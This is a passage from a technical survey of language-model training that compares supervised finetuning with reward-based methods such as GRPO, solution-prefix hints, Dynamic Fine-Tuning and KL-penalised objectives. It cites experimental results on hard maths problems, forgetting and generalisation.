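In the table, adding easier problems to GRPO raised AIME scores but lowered pass@1 on the hard set, from 13.6% to 8.2% and then to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the tasks that already earn reward and stalls on the others. Ray interference is a case of the conflict between prompts that Barakat and colleagues analysed. In a small experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, progress on the hard problem slowed greatly when the easy one was unrelated to it, but much less, if at all, when the two were closely related.

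The larger set of easier problems may also have left fewer hard ones in each batch. But POPE reached 14.0% with the same 1,000 easier problems, so this dilution doesn't fully explain the result. These experiments also mixed the problems instead of ordering them, and a curriculum that drops easy problems once the model has learned them might do better.

### Prefixes from the model's own answers

POPE needs a human solution for every problem, but Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, get their prefixes from the model itself. They used a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on reasoning examples, and took 1,000 problems that it had failed in all 512 attempts. They kept sampling until the model produced one correct answer to each problem, then cut each answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length to make the prefixes.

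PrefixRL puts the prefix at the start of the model's answer instead of in the prompt. The prefix tokens are masked out of the loss, so the gradient again comes only from the continuation. Training used the 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals.

PrefixRL can be compared fairly with SFT because both methods can use the same correct answers. At equal compute, including the search, PrefixRL was over 45 percentage points more accurate on the original training problems than SFT followed by reward training. It also reached the same reward with about half the compute. SFT on so few answers had sharply reduced the model's entropy, and reward training reduced it further. On AIME 2025, PrefixRL raised pass@1 from 38.2% to 61.3%.

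Setlur and colleagues also trained only on prefixed problems, and accuracy still rose on the original problems, an effect they call back-generalisation. Gains appeared first at prefix lengths close to those used in training, then spread to shorter ones. The transfer took much longer when all the training prefixes were very long.

The model learned to do more than copy the prefixes. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations used it. During training, the model used that theorem less and made more use of a theorem of Dirichlet that had initially appeared in under 2% of continuations. Its answers to the original problem changed in the same way.

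A search still has to find at least one correct answer to each problem. If that takes too much compute, another model can supply the prefixes. Prefixes from a Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own.

### Does a hint change the objective?

Users won't supply part of a solution with their question, so a model that succeeds only with such hints is of little use. Setlur and colleagues prove that a model which maximises reward on the original problems and the prefixed ones (those that include the start of a solution) together also maximises it on the originals, provided some model of the same kind can reproduce the correct answers. The proof covers only models that have reached this maximum, and before then the gradient from prefixed problems may not help with the originals.

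Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, correct for the mismatch. Their method samples answers with the hint but reweights them according to how likely they would be without it. For a whole answer $y$, the weight is

$$\rho(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{problem})}{p(y \mid \text{problem and hint})}$$

Let $p$ be the pass rate without the hint and $q$ the pass rate with it. The average weight is $p/q$ for correct answers and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for wrong ones. With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.5$, these averages are 0.002 and about 2. An answer that simply follows the hint gets little credit, while one the model might have found without the hint gets more.

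But an exact correction also removes the benefit of the hint from the expected gradient. With the advantage measured from the hinted pass rate $q$, the corrected gradient is

$$p(1-q)\,g^+ - q(1-p)\,g^-$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the averages of $\nabla \log p(y|x)$ over the correct and wrong answers the model gives without the hint. Since $p\,g^+ + (1-p)\,g^- = 0$, this simplifies to $p\,g^+$, which is the original reward gradient and just as small as before. Agrawal and colleagues argue that failed answers still provide an update on hard problems, but averaged over those failures it nearly cancels.

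The practical algorithm weights each token by its own ratio, whereas the exact correction would multiply the ratios together. Later tokens in an answer often follow from the earlier ones, so many of these ratios are probably close to 1. The update then keeps part of the signal from the hint.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on 595 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. They used their own versions of POPE and PrefixRL. The second and fourth columns give pass@1 in per cent on hard training problems, and the third and fifth give the average over three benchmarks.

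| Method | 7B, hard problems | 7B, benchmarks | 3B, hard problems | 3B, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 26.8 | 0.3 | 22.0 |
| GRPO | 1.0 | 27.8 | 1.0 | 23.5 |
| PrefixRL | 4.0 | 28.4 | 4.5 | 23.4 |
| POPE | 6.8 | 30.3 | 6.1 | 24.0 |
| Off-Context GRPO | 6.2 | 31.7 | 1.3 | 25.2 |

The 3B results look like the expected trade-off. The correction gave the best benchmark scores but almost no progress on the hard problems, while the uncorrected methods improved on the hard problems with little benefit elsewhere. With a 1.5B model, PrefixRL scored below GRPO on the benchmarks, 16.4% to 17.6%. The 3B and 1.5B figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

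### How much of the solution to reveal

A longer prefix makes a problem easier, though even the whole solution doesn't guarantee success. Agrawal and colleagues found that giving the model the whole solution raised its success rate on a set of hard MATH problems from 9% to 79%. A fixed prefix also makes the problem too easy as the model improves, until every answer in the group is correct and the gradient vanishes again.

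*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the solution prefixes during training to keep about half of the answers correct, the rate at which the variance of a 0/1 reward is largest. Every ten steps, the algorithm lengthens all the prefixes if the recent success rate is below 50% and shortens them if it is above. Harder problems get somewhat more of the solution than easier ones. During the last fifth of training, an upper limit on prefix length shrinks to zero, so the model finishes by practising without help.

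Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems, giving every method the same training compute. The table shows pass@1 on held-out problems.

| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| GRPO without the never-solved problems | 30.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| PrefixRL with fixed prefix lengths | 36.2% |
| Adaptive prefixes | 48.2% |

Dropping the never-solved problems made little difference, which fits with GRPO learning almost nothing from them. Adjusting the prefix length mattered more than the exact target. Targets from 37.5% to 62.5% gave accuracies of 46.5% to 48.2%, and a target of 12.5% gave 41.9%, still better than fixed lengths. When training ended without withdrawing the prefixes, accuracy was 44.8%, so most of the gain had already transferred to problems given without a prefix.

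After training, the model solved about 17% of the problems it had originally failed in all 16 attempts, this time in a single attempt and without a prefix. Sixteen failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem, and Beliaev gives no comparable figure for ordinary GRPO. The compute comparison also leaves out the one-time computation needed to choose the initial prefixes. These large gains need replication because they come from a single researcher who has not released the training code.

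### The base-model barrier

Without hints or demonstrations, reward training depends on what the base model can already produce. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study linear autoregressive models in which training changes only the final layer. In these models, the number of scored answers needed grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the likelihood the base model gives to the correct answer. This number can grow exponentially with answer length when the base model does no better than chance.

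The cost of reducing the average error depends on the prompts the model handles worst. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$ as the likelihood of the correct answer at the boundary of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, their method needs about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{Q(\varepsilon)} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

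scored answers, where $\gamma$ is again the margin between correct and wrong tokens. Suppose the correct answer has a likelihood of 1% at the 10% quantile but only one in a billion at the 5% quantile. An error of 10% then takes about $110/\gamma^2$ scored answers, and an error of 5% takes about $10^9/\gamma^2$.

In the worst case, better supervised training can't raise the likelihood on the worst prompts without more labelled examples. Supervised training on $n$ labelled examples reaches an error of about $1/(\gamma^2 n)$. At error levels well below that, every supervised method can leave the corresponding likelihood quantile no better than chance. Reward training from such a model may need exponentially many scored answers to get below the error that supervised training reached.

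Measurements on the MATH-500 benchmark are consistent with this. The finished Qwen3-8B had higher likelihood quantiles than its base model over most of the range, but on the worst prompts the estimate was zero for both. As with the 128 failed attempts at the start of this section, the number of samples was limited, so the true probability may be small but positive.

The theorem describes a worst case, so it doesn't rule out progress on particular tasks. In a deep network, training on some prompts also changes the features used for others. Most reasoning problems also have many correct solutions, and the chance of reaching any one of them is the sum of their probabilities. Success with hints doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a learner that has only the base model and a reward for the finished answer.

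### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward scores an answer while the model is still writing it, which in this setting removes the need for exponentially many samples. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's algorithm first samples a complete answer and trains on it if it is correct. Otherwise, it builds an answer token by token. At each position it draws candidate tokens, half the time from the base model and half the time at random, until one keeps the answer so far correct.

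Finding a ten-token answer by chance with a vocabulary of ten tokens takes about ten billion attempts if only complete answers earn a reward, but about 100 with a check after every token. These checks also mean that the base model only needs a reasonable chance of producing each correct token after correct earlier tokens, rather than the whole answer. Supervised training teaches the model to do this.

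However, the process reward in the theorem is very informative. It shows at every position whether the answer so far matches the start of the one correct answer, so anyone could recover the complete demonstration by checking enough tokens. Real tasks rarely come with such a reward. A checker for mathematical proofs, for instance, would have to accept any beginning that could lead to a valid proof and reject all others. If it gave the same score to every next step the model was likely to take, the gradient at that step would vanish too.

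## When is a supervised gradient large but unhelpful?

A demonstration supplies a gradient even on problems the model never solves, but following that gradient can make the model worse. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, for example, imitating complete human solutions lowered the model's accuracy on AIME 2025. SFT can do harm if the demonstrations contain mistakes, a few unlikely tokens dominate the update, the demonstrations are so unlike the model's own writing that other abilities suffer, or the model learns a pattern that works only on the training prompts.

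### Demonstrations that contain mistakes

The average SFT gradient is zero when the model gives each answer as often as the demonstrations do, including the wrong answers. Suppose a question has one right reply and one wrong one, the model answers correctly 90% of the time, and 30% of the demonstrations are wrong. The average slope on the right reply's logit is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so training lowers the pass rate to 70%. The reward gradient on the same question has a slope of +0.09. The supervised gradient is more than twice as large and points in exactly the opposite direction.

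Wrong demonstrations have a disproportionate effect when the model is already usually right. If the model gives the right reply probability 0.9 and a wrong reply 0.1, a demonstration of the wrong reply has a slope of 0.9 on that reply's logit, while a correct demonstration has a slope of only 0.1 on the right reply's logit. On a single prompt, accuracy falls whenever the demonstrations' error rate exceeds the model's own, so a more accurate model needs demonstrations with fewer errors.

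Correct demonstrations can also leave a model badly prepared for its own mistakes. During SFT, the model predicts every token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, so it never practises continuing from its own wrong steps. Jiang and colleagues note that errors can compound as a result.

### Unlikely tokens

SFT's implicit weight of $1/p$ cancels, as explained earlier, so the slope on a demonstrated token's logit is $1-p$ and never exceeds 1. *On the Generalization of SFT* nevertheless attributes SFT's poor generalisation to this weight, and Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, describe a gradient explosion.

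Unlikely tokens dominate because the size of each token's slope is one minus its probability. If a demonstration has 100 tokens, and the model gives 90 of them a probability of 0.95 and the other ten a probability of 0.1, the slopes add up to 4.5 on the likely tokens and 9 on the unlikely ones. A tenth of the tokens therefore supplies two thirds of the total.

This is useful if the ten tokens contain the step the model was missing, but they may instead reflect the writer's habits. *On the Generalization of SFT* found that most of the training tokens with the lowest probabilities were punctuation or common words such as "the" and "let". Training a model to replace its own connecting words with someone else's produces a large gradient but teaches it no mathematics.

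### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the remedy in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t, \qquad p_t = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The stop-gradient operator $\text{sg}$ makes the software treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Without it, the loss would be $-p\log p$. When $p$ is below 0.37, this loss shrinks as $p$ falls, so training would make unlikely demonstrated tokens even less likely.

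Under the argument about the implicit weight, the loss should be multiplied by the probability of the whole answer. For a long answer, that probability is so small that the loss almost disappears. With this weight, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.75% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 15.92% before training. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.21%, and weighting each token separately gave 31.58%. Since the whole-answer weight is closest to the theory and didn't improve the model, the theory doesn't explain why weighting each token separately works.

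In the main experiment, each model trained on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT dataset. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the same five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

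SFT lowered accuracy on some harder benchmarks where DFT did not. The smaller Qwen model scored 15.9% on OlympiadBench before finetuning, 12.6% after SFT and 27.1% after DFT. In a programming experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2% on the HumanEval benchmark before finetuning, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT.

Gan and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for DFT on the same mathematics dataset. Averaged over six benchmarks, DFT beat SFT by 49.7% to 46.8% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 56.8% to 53.6% on the larger one. For the smaller model, the two papers report similar MATH scores for DFT (64.9% and 64.4%) but very different scores for SFT (43.8% and 60.7%). DFT's advantage therefore depends heavily on how researchers train and test the SFT model.

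### What DFT gives up

Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, multiplying by $p$ gives

$$p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$$

DFT maximizes the probability of each demonstrated token, whereas SFT maximizes its log probability. This reduces the slope on the token's logit from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, the same factor that makes the reward gradient vanish for small $p$. In the three-reply example, DFT on a demonstration of C has a slope of +0.000999 on C's logit, equal to the slope of the expected reward when only C earns a reward. Starting from a probability of 0.1% in the two-label example, DFT and reward training both take 506 units of time, while SFT takes 4.0. DFT therefore lacks the large gradient on unlikely answers that distinguished SFT from reward training.

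DFT keeps two of SFT's other advantages. It always has a demonstration to learn from, so it doesn't need to sample a good response by luck, and it conditions each token on the demonstration's earlier tokens. In the earlier ten-token example, DFT's slope on each demonstrated token is 0.09, compared with 0.9 for SFT.

Averaged over the demonstrations for a given context, DFT's gradient is $\sum_y D(y)\,\nabla p(y)$. This is the policy gradient for a reward equal to $D(y)$, the share of demonstrations that continue with token $y$, so the most common token gets the highest reward. In the example with 30% wrong demonstrations, DFT has a slope of +0.036 on the right reply, compared with −0.2 for SFT, so it improves accuracy. If most demonstrations were wrong, DFT would make the model wrong every time.

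The more common continuation also takes over when both are good. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised DFT in which every step fits the currently weighted data perfectly. Each step multiplies the model's distribution by the data's, so the most common continuation eventually takes all the probability. If experts choose B 60% of the time and C 40%, and the model initially gives them equal probability, ten such steps raise B to 98%, whereas SFT would settle at 60%.

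### When the trade pays off

DFT should help when the model's own preferences are mostly right and hurt when they are not. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested this with the family of losses

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

whose slope on the demonstrated token has size $p^\alpha(1-p)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 this becomes the SFT loss, and $\alpha = 1$ gives DFT's gradient. They sorted tasks by the average probability that the untrained model gives to the demonstrations' tokens. It was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, about 0.5 on medical reasoning, and about 0.01 on puzzles made of words drawn in text characters.

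On mathematics, DFT ($\alpha = 1$) beat SFT for all four models in the main comparison. The two were nearly tied on medical questions, and SFT won on the puzzles. This pattern is expected from the slopes, because at a probability of 0.01, DFT's slope is a hundredth of SFT's. *On the Generalization of SFT* found a similar failure on factual questions from Natural Questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The model assigns low probability to the tokens of a fact it hasn't learned, so DFT gives those tokens little weight.

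Li and colleagues also ran ordinary SFT but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7% with SFT on all tokens, 36.5% with $\alpha = 1$, and 38.2% with the skipping rule. For the other three models, the skipping rule and $\alpha = 1$ scored within a point of each other. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens rather than from the precise weight on the rest.

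### Other ways to weight demonstrations

GFT applies DFT's weight only to tokens below a probability threshold and uses the full SFT loss for the rest. It also replaces the single demonstration with a group of eight answers, some from a teacher model and some from the model being trained, and weights them by group-relative advantage. On the smaller Qwen model, GFT averaged 54.9%, against 49.7% for DFT and 49.4% for GRPO.

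*PriFT* (2026) takes the weights from a frozen copy of the initial model, so the weights don't sharpen as training goes on. Hu and colleagues show that the optimum is then proportional to the data distribution times the frozen model's distribution. This prevents the collapse onto one continuation, but it still makes new behaviour hard to teach. If the demonstrations are 60% B and 40% C, and the frozen model gives B and C probabilities of 0.399 and 0.001, the optimum gives C a probability of only 0.17%.

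Hu and colleagues' own method gives the frozen copy the correct final answer when it computes the weights. By Bayes' rule, a token's weight is then its probability without the answer, multiplied by the factor by which the token makes the correct answer more likely. An unlikely step can therefore keep a substantial weight if the frozen copy gives the correct answer a much higher probability after that step.

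*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) weights whole demonstrations by one minus the model's current pass rate on the prompt, estimated from two sampled answers. This favours hard prompts and is compatible with DFT, which favours easy tokens. On a prompt the model already solves, a demonstration mostly moves probability between correct answers, and the weighting removes that update. With Qwen3-1.7B, SFT lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.4% to 52.2%, while the weighted version raised it to 57.4% and GRPO, with eight samples per prompt, raised it to 59.4%. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, SFT reached 24.2% on MATH-500 with or without the weighting, and GRPO reached 36.2%.

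### Losing other abilities

SFT can improve a model on a new task while damaging its older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO had a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. They ran dozens of settings of each method to compare models with equal accuracy on the new task, and used six unrelated benchmarks to measure older abilities. GRPO left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

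Shenfeld and colleagues showed that forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original and finetuned models, measured on the new task's prompts. They used a small image classifier whose task was to identify digits as even or odd, with any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of which method produced the model, while the size of the parameter change explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

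Reward training tends to keep this divergence small when a task has several correct answers. Suppose B and C are both correct in the three-reply example. Removing A and keeping B and C in their original proportions gives a divergence of 0.916 from the initial model, the smallest that any fully correct model can have. Putting all the probability on B, the likelier of the two, gives 0.919. SFT on demonstrations of C gives 6.9, although the resulting model is no more accurate than the other two.

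Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training finds the correct policy with the smallest divergence from the original model. Their theorem and these figures use the divergence of the trained model from the original, but the divergence in the opposite direction predicted forgetting best. In the digit experiment, the divergence used in the theorem predicted forgetting nearly as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

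*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that training does more damage to general ability on tokens where the model is confident in one continuation and the demonstration contains another. Skipping tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy greatly reduced this damage. Low probability alone doesn't identify these tokens, since a token can also be unlikely because the model is undecided among many continuations. The paper's own method therefore weights each token by entropy, so that the model still learns from tokens where it is undecided.

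Hu and colleagues found that DFT moved the model much further from its starting point than SFT did, as measured by KL divergence, even though DFT also shrinks the updates on surprising tokens, which might be expected to reduce forgetting. The model drifted because DFT kept sharpening the tokens it favoured. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a KL penalty towards the base model to stop this drift. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using DFT with this penalty, at a strength of 0.1, on a 744-billion-parameter model.

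Conflicts between tasks also appear when developers merge separately finetuned models by combining their parameters. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks with SFT and with GRPO, then merged the resulting models in pairs. With the TIES merging method, the SFT models lost 19% of their performance on average and the GRPO models lost 7.1%. The gap was smaller with plain parameter averaging, where the SFT models lost 22% and the GRPO models 17%.

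Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to smaller updates. After training on mathematics, the parameter change had a length of 6.50 with SFT and 0.78 with GRPO. They prove that the mean absolute advantage on a prompt is at most its reward standard deviation, so the reward gradient usefully vanishes once the model has mastered a prompt. But when they added random changes as large as those from merging, both kinds of model kept their performance, so the direction of the SFT updates must matter as well.

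### Patterns that fail on changed tasks

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether finetuned models cope with a change of rules. In GeneralPoints, the model combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model navigates city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" or "right" in the test. Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute. The figures are percentages on the changed tasks, and for the two navigation tests with new directions they measure accuracy per step.

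| Changed task | Shared starting model | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards in images, new suit colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

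Every score fell with more SFT and rose with PPO. The PPO set-up also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a verifier. On the text card game with new values, PPO gained 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 with one, at equal compute. The initial SFT was also necessary, since every PPO run that started from the base model failed to improve.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang et al., 2025) traced much of the failure to training prompts that never vary. If every prompt gives the same rules, a model can reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring them. The paper tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. To separate ignoring the instructions from being unable to play, a control gave the four moves new names in the prompt but still accepted only the old names in scoring. An SFT model that scored 0% when the new names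 were required succeeded 93% of the time in this control, so it could play but had kept using the old names.

To fix this, they used random words to name the four moves in each training example and varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they added written-out reasoning to the demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. "Original rule change" means the card values that Chu and colleagues used in their test.

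| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, hardest level | Cards, as trained | Cards, original rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 | 84–92 | 9 | 78 | 7 |
| SFT with reasoning | 100 | 22–80 | 28 | 95 | 86 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 97–100 | 40 | 96 | 89 |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 90 | 55–76 | 10 | 93 | 80 |

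The Sokoban result for renamed moves is strong evidence that the training data caused the failure. The loss function stayed the same, a search algorithm supplied the answers, and varying the prompts raised success from zero to at least 84%. But on the original rule change, varying the prompts alone barely helped. Success there required written-out reasoning, which Lin and colleagues took from a Qwen3-8B model they had first trained on the same tasks with rewards. SFT can pass such skills on, but this experiment doesn't show that it can produce them without reward training at some stage.

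The comparison with GRPO is also somewhat biased toward SFT. Lin and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its average on the reported tests. The GRPO runs may have been far from their best, since the Llama version solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles even under the training rules. Chu and colleagues' PPO runs also improved on changed rules without varied training prompts, whereas SFT requires the developer to anticipate what might change and vary it in the prompts.

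Demonstrations with reasoning can teach a surface pattern. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, discuss an earlier experiment that varied how often the demonstrations corrected a mistake. The finetuned models wrote fluent remarks about rechecking their work, but corrected a wrong answer only 3% to 5% of the time, whatever the share of corrections in the data.

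### The loss, the data and the model's own samples

*On the Generalization of SFT* includes a set of runs that separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the answers' source. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained either on the NuminaMath solutions or on about 140,000 correct answers that it had sampled itself before training. The table gives its average accuracy in per cent.

| Loss | NuminaMath solutions | The model's own correct answers |
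|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.0 | 24.0 |
| DFT | 31.6 | 35.4 |

Changing the loss added 11 to 14 points, and changing the data added 4 to 6. GRPO reached 32.0% with four samples per question. So part of SFT's weakness on this task comes from the loss, although Gan and colleagues' stronger SFT baseline suggests the true effect is smaller.

For forgetting, the source of the answers matters more than whether training uses negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. GRPO and a simpler method trained on fresh samples from the model. The simpler method used only the correct samples, with the ordinary SFT loss. SFT and SimPO trained on fixed answers from elsewhere, and SimPO also used wrong answers as negative examples. The two methods that used fresh samples forgot little, and the two that used fixed answers forgot much more, with or without negative examples.

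Ren and colleagues disagree with Shenfeld and colleagues about negative examples. When Ren and colleagues removed wrong answers from GRPO's updates, average performance on three tasks fell from 73.4% to 68.8%, and the models lost more performance when merged. Both findings can be true, because losing old abilities differs from conflicting with another finetuned model, and because Shenfeld and colleagues ran their four-way test on a single task.

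A model doesn't have to train on its own samples to avoid forgetting, either. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its original distribution. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reward training did. For a language model, sampling answers and keeping the correct ones gives exactly this closest distribution. On prompts the model never solves, sampling produces no correct answers, so the demonstrations have to come from a distribution further from the model's own.

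## What can demonstrations and rewards each express about human preferences?

Even with exact gradients and unlimited time, SFT and reward training would produce different models. SFT reproduces how often each answer appears in the demonstrations. Reward training without a penalty puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. If several answers tie for the top score, any split of the probability between them is optimal.

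### The optimum with a KL penalty

A KL penalty gives reward training a single optimum, which lies between the reference model and the highest-scoring answer. For one prompt, the objective for a distribution $q$ over answers is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y) \log\frac{q(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Write $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and combine the two sums:

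$$-\beta \sum_y q(y) \log\frac{q(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't sum to one, but they do after we divide them by their total, $Z$. The objective then becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*), \qquad q^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Only the divergence depends on $q$, and it is zero only when $q = q^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered results from control theory.

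Take the original three-reply model as the reference, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for A, B and C.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.522 | 0.002 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.107 | 0.867 | 0.026 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.724 | 0.269 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.99 |

If one answer's reward is higher than another's by $\Delta$, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. B starts out 399 times as likely as C, so C becomes more likely than B only when $\beta$ is below about 0.083. The table shows the end point of training, which may take very long to reach when C starts out this rare.

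Demonstrations can specify a mixture of answers more directly than rewards can. Suppose B and C are equally good and developers want the model to give each half the time. With SFT, they can supply equal numbers of both. Equal rewards would leave B 399 times as common as C at the KL-penalised optimum, because the reference model rarely gives C. To get an even split, developers would have to make C's reward exceed B's by $\beta \ln 399 \approx 6\beta$, even though C is no better. A suitable reward can produce any mixture of answers the reference model gives, but that reward may no longer measure quality alone.

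The two methods also fail differently when a network can't match its target exactly. SFT minimises $\text{KL}(D\,\|\,p)$, apart from a constant, while reward training minimises $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q^*)$. If the target is half B and half C, a model that gives only B has an infinite divergence under SFT but a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ under reward training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses this difference to explain why reward-trained models settle on a few kinds of solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that a weak KL penalty may not prevent this. With 0/1 rewards, the ideal optimum under a very weak penalty keeps all correct answers in their original proportions, but a network that can't represent that distribution may do better on the objective by repeating a few answers it reliably gets right.

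*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the pressure to concentrate probability by dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If we hold that divisor fixed when differentiating, the gradient is the same as for SFT on a dataset in which each outcome appears in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for outcomes A, B and C, the model would end up giving B a third of the time and C two thirds of the time.

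### What each signal leaves out

A demonstration specifies one acceptable answer word for word, but it doesn't show how bad the alternatives are. Suppose a model gives a toxic reply A, worth −1, with probability 0.600, a decent reply B, worth 0.9, with probability 0.399, and the ideal reply C, worth 1, with probability 0.001. SFT on C has slopes of −0.600 on A's logit and −0.399 on B's, which depend only on the probabilities of those replies. The slopes of the expected reward are −0.456 on A, +0.455 on B and +0.001 on C. Reward training therefore moves the model quickly from the toxic reply to the decent one but hardly teaches it the ideal one.

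A rater can score these replies without being able to write C. Raters can recognise a prejudiced answer, or pick the clearer of two explanations, even when they couldn't write a good answer themselves. But the model receives their judgment only as a single number. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) lists what is missing from a comparison: the annotator's reasons, the strength of the preference, and whether it reflects personal taste or a view of the public good. Annotators also can't use a comparison to raise a concern that neither answer touches on. The author of a demonstration can write reasons into the answer.

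### Why training through a reward model can work better

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training a reward model first should work better than training the language model directly on people's comparisons. Processing data can't add information about its source (the data processing inequality), so the reward model contains nothing about people's preferences that wasn't in the comparisons or the pretrained network. Answers sampled from the language model add no new human judgments either.

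Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the detour. Rearranging the formula for $q^*$ gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{q^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $\log Z$ cancels. We can therefore put the language model's log-probabilities into that loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimum if the reward model and the language model can represent the same reward functions, the set of models being optimised over includes the optimal one, and optimisation is exact.

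In practice the results differ. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using DPO's loss both offline and online. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst as a pair. The reward model started from the same SFT model as DPO and learned from the same comparisons. The table gives the percentage of each model's summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a human-written one, using figures from the revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

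| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
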